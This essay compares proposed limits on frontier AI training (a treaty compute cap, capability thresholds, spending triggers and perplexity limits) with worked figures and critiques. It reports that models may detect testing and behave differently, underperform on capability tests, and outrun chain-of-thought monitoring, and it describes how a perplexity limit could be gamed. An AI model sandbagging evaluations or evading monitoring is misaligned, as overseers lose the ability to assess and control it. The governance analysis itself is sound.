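Licensing finished weights is of little use once somebody publishes an equally capable model. Some proposals would therefore apply earlier, while a developer is training a model or deciding whether to train it. Four of them differ mainly in what they measure: the computation used in training, what the finished model can do, how much the developer spends, or how well the model predicts text.

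The same tests apply to each proposed line. A developer should be able to tell before training whether a model will cross the line. Cheating should be difficult, and a rival government should be able to detect it. The line should still separate dangerous models from harmless ones a few years later.

### A treaty cap on training compute

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is safe to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Existing applications could continue, but new training would face these limits:

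| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | allowed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | allowed if declared and monitored |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations, or post-training with more than 10^23 | banned |
| Running a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips | allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | banned |

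The cap of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the European threshold, and training above it would be banned, whereas crossing the European threshold triggers a duty to test and report. The cap would rule out another model like Trinity Large, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations to train. A model like Llama 3 8B, at roughly 7 × 10^23, would be legal but monitored. Without the separate limit on post-training, a developer could keep improving an existing large model with reinforcement learning.

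The cluster limit makes the cap enforceable. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers. At 40% of their peak speed they perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban would take years.

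That margin shrinks as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, what took 10^24 operations at the start would take 10^23 a year later. The same sixteen chips could do that in six months. After another year, they would need only 18 days. This is why the draft also restricts research and lets the treaty's agency lower the thresholds. Without the research restrictions, the agency would have to keep cutting the cluster limit until it covered ordinary office equipment.

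The research ban would also be the hardest part for a rival state to check. Inspectors can count chips, and a large data centre is difficult to hide because of its power supply and cooling, but a better training algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues propose to enforce the ban with legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, and they treat distrust between the parties as the central design problem. They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

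A compute cap does well on measurement in advance and, for large training runs, on verification. Its stability depends entirely on slowing research. I would be wary of any compute treaty that didn't do this, since the cap would probably stop meaning much within two or three years.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Developers' own safety frameworks set thresholds based directly on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One way to reach the High threshold for cyberattacks is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model that reaches a High threshold needs stronger safeguards before OpenAI releases it.

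This wording describes the harm, so it covers small, efficient or distilled models as well as large ones. Fixing the baseline at 2021 also keeps the threshold from rising as each generation of models becomes ordinary. But "meaningful" and "reasonably" leave a lot to judgement, so two honest testers could disagree about the same model.

Testers usually start with cheap tests, such as questions about laboratory work or practice hacking exercises, and move to expensive ones if a model does well. The most informative test for weapons is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic ran one on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, asking participants to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with the model scored about two and a half times as high as the other group. Anthropic could not determine whether the model had passed the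 company's threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model succeeds at a task once in every 100 attempts, testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no success at all. With the same model, an attacker who can check each result automatically and try 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed. A hundred straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%.

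Testers may also miss an ability that a model has because they use poor prompts, leave out software tools that an attacker would add, or allow too little computation per answer. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, so his warning applies to his own company's tests.

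Capability thresholds are the hardest to measure in advance, because a model must at least partly exist before anyone can test it. A rival state would need access to the model and would have to trust that the developer had supplied the right version. Sharing the most revealing tests could also teach the other side something about weapons.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) called for turning such frameworks into widely mandated safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. That would at least stop each company from judging its own compliance.

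### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies instead of deciding which individual models the law covers. They suggested a trigger based on annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. California's revenue test is similar, but it applies only to developers that have already crossed a compute threshold.

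The argument for regulating companies is that much of the risk comes from what they do, not from the properties of one product. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or protect its weights badly. A law that starts with individual models can miss this conduct.

A December 2026 disclosure strengthens the case for a spending test. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had assumed much higher figures. Those models would fall below the compute thresholds in California and New York, but a spending test would cover the company regardless of the size of its training runs.

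Companies plan their budgets a year ahead, so a spending test is easy to apply in advance. It would be harder to apply to a conglomerate that could book AI research under another heading. The test also misses anyone who reaches a dangerous capability on a small budget, for example by distilling a published model. Nor does it cover a thief who runs stolen weights, because the thief is not a developer.

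The proposal looks weakest as a rule between rival states. American officials could demand a Californian company's accounts but not a Chinese one's, and a military laboratory may not publish any. Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about domestic regulation, so this objection applies only to using their idea in a treaty.

Once a law covers a developer, somebody still has to decide what to inspect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of a developer's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Counting the operations in a single model would not reveal any of these. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

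### What perplexity measures

The newest candidate measures how well a model predicts text. Before post-training, a language model has learned to assign a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that it gives the token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. For a four-token text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative natural logarithms add up to 4.61, so the average is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 3.2 equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

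Researchers usually report the average before taking the exponential, here 1.15, and call it log-perplexity or loss. Calculating it takes little compute. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to do it for a small model in a few lines of code.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026 and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

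The proposal is for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's evaluations show that this method is becoming less reliable.

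Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They support limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post doesn't give a figure for the first limit, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but no developer could break the rule until the first limit has a figure.

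A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap, which is that better pre-training methods don't loosen it. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, the compute count falls tenfold but the perplexity stays the same. Developers can also forecast the loss from smaller experiments and measure it during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed the line.

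The forecast would need frequent updates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

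### Kaplan's reply and the evidence on post-training

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which is its most important limitation. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. The figures come from the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

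| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) also noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite almost three years of progress between them.

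Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or evaluate a model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. Lorica (2026), summarising the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

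Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study from a few days earlier, quantifies the first objection. It separates the effect of perplexity from that of release date in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed perplexity limit, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%.

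On that estimate, a perplexity limit could roughly halve the speed of progress, a substantial effect despite the objection that it limits the wrong thing. The estimate may not carry over to closed models, and it may be too optimistic because developers who couldn't improve pre-training would put more money and people into everything else.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had considered most of these problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* two days before Kaplan's reply. They think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject the perplexity limit. On unused discoveries, they answer that a delay is still worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer a version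 that also restricted research on pre-training methods, but such restrictions are the hardest part of the MIRI treaty.

### Different tokens and deliberate failures

The published figures can't yet support a common limit, because each company measures loss on its own data and divides text into tokens differently. OpenAI, for example, used text from its own codebase. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token.

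Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a sentence of 50 characters, and the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 10 for both. If one model divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.71, making the second look far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test set.

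The choice of test text may matter less than critics feared. Some suspected that OpenAI's curve fell so quickly because newer models had trained on more code, but Ivanov tested models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text and got about the same result with each.

Deliberate cheating is a harder problem. Developers normally want low perplexity, but under a perplexity limit they would want it to be high. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable.

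A milder version would be harder to spot. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 assigned a probability of one in a billion to one in every hundred correct tokens, its log-perplexity would rise to about 0.90, close to GPT-4's level. A short round of further training might reverse the change. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and try to restore hidden abilities, as well as run the test.

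A rival state would need the same access, including to the version of the model before post-training, which developers often keep private. It would also need proof that the finished product came from the model it tested. Counting chips in a data centre reveals much less about a competitor's methods than such access would.

### How the four proposals compare

| Proposal | Measurable in advance | Hard to game | Verifiable by a rival state | Stable over time |
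|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | yes | fairly, for large runs | best of the four, through chips | only if research slows |
| Capability threshold | no | no, since a model can underperform | only with access to the model | fairly, though tests need replacing |
| Developer's spending | yes | partly, given good accounts | poorly | moderately, as costs fall |
| Perplexity limit | roughly, from forecasts | no, without expert auditors | only with deep access | better than compute, but misses post-training |

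A treaty between governments that distrust each other almost has to start with compute, because chips are the only thing here that inspectors can count without seeing a developer's secrets. Domestic regulators can demand more access. They would cover more of the risk by using a spending test to select companies and capability tests to decide on safeguards than by using either perplexity or compute alone.

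Faisal reports that Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. This alternative covers what loss doesn't measure, but it lacks the simple number that made Pachocki's proposal attractive, and developers would still have to agree on a level for each measure.

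They would also have to agree on when to lift a limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A perplexity limit of 0.70 is at least a definite number, but nobody has yet defined how good a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would have to be.
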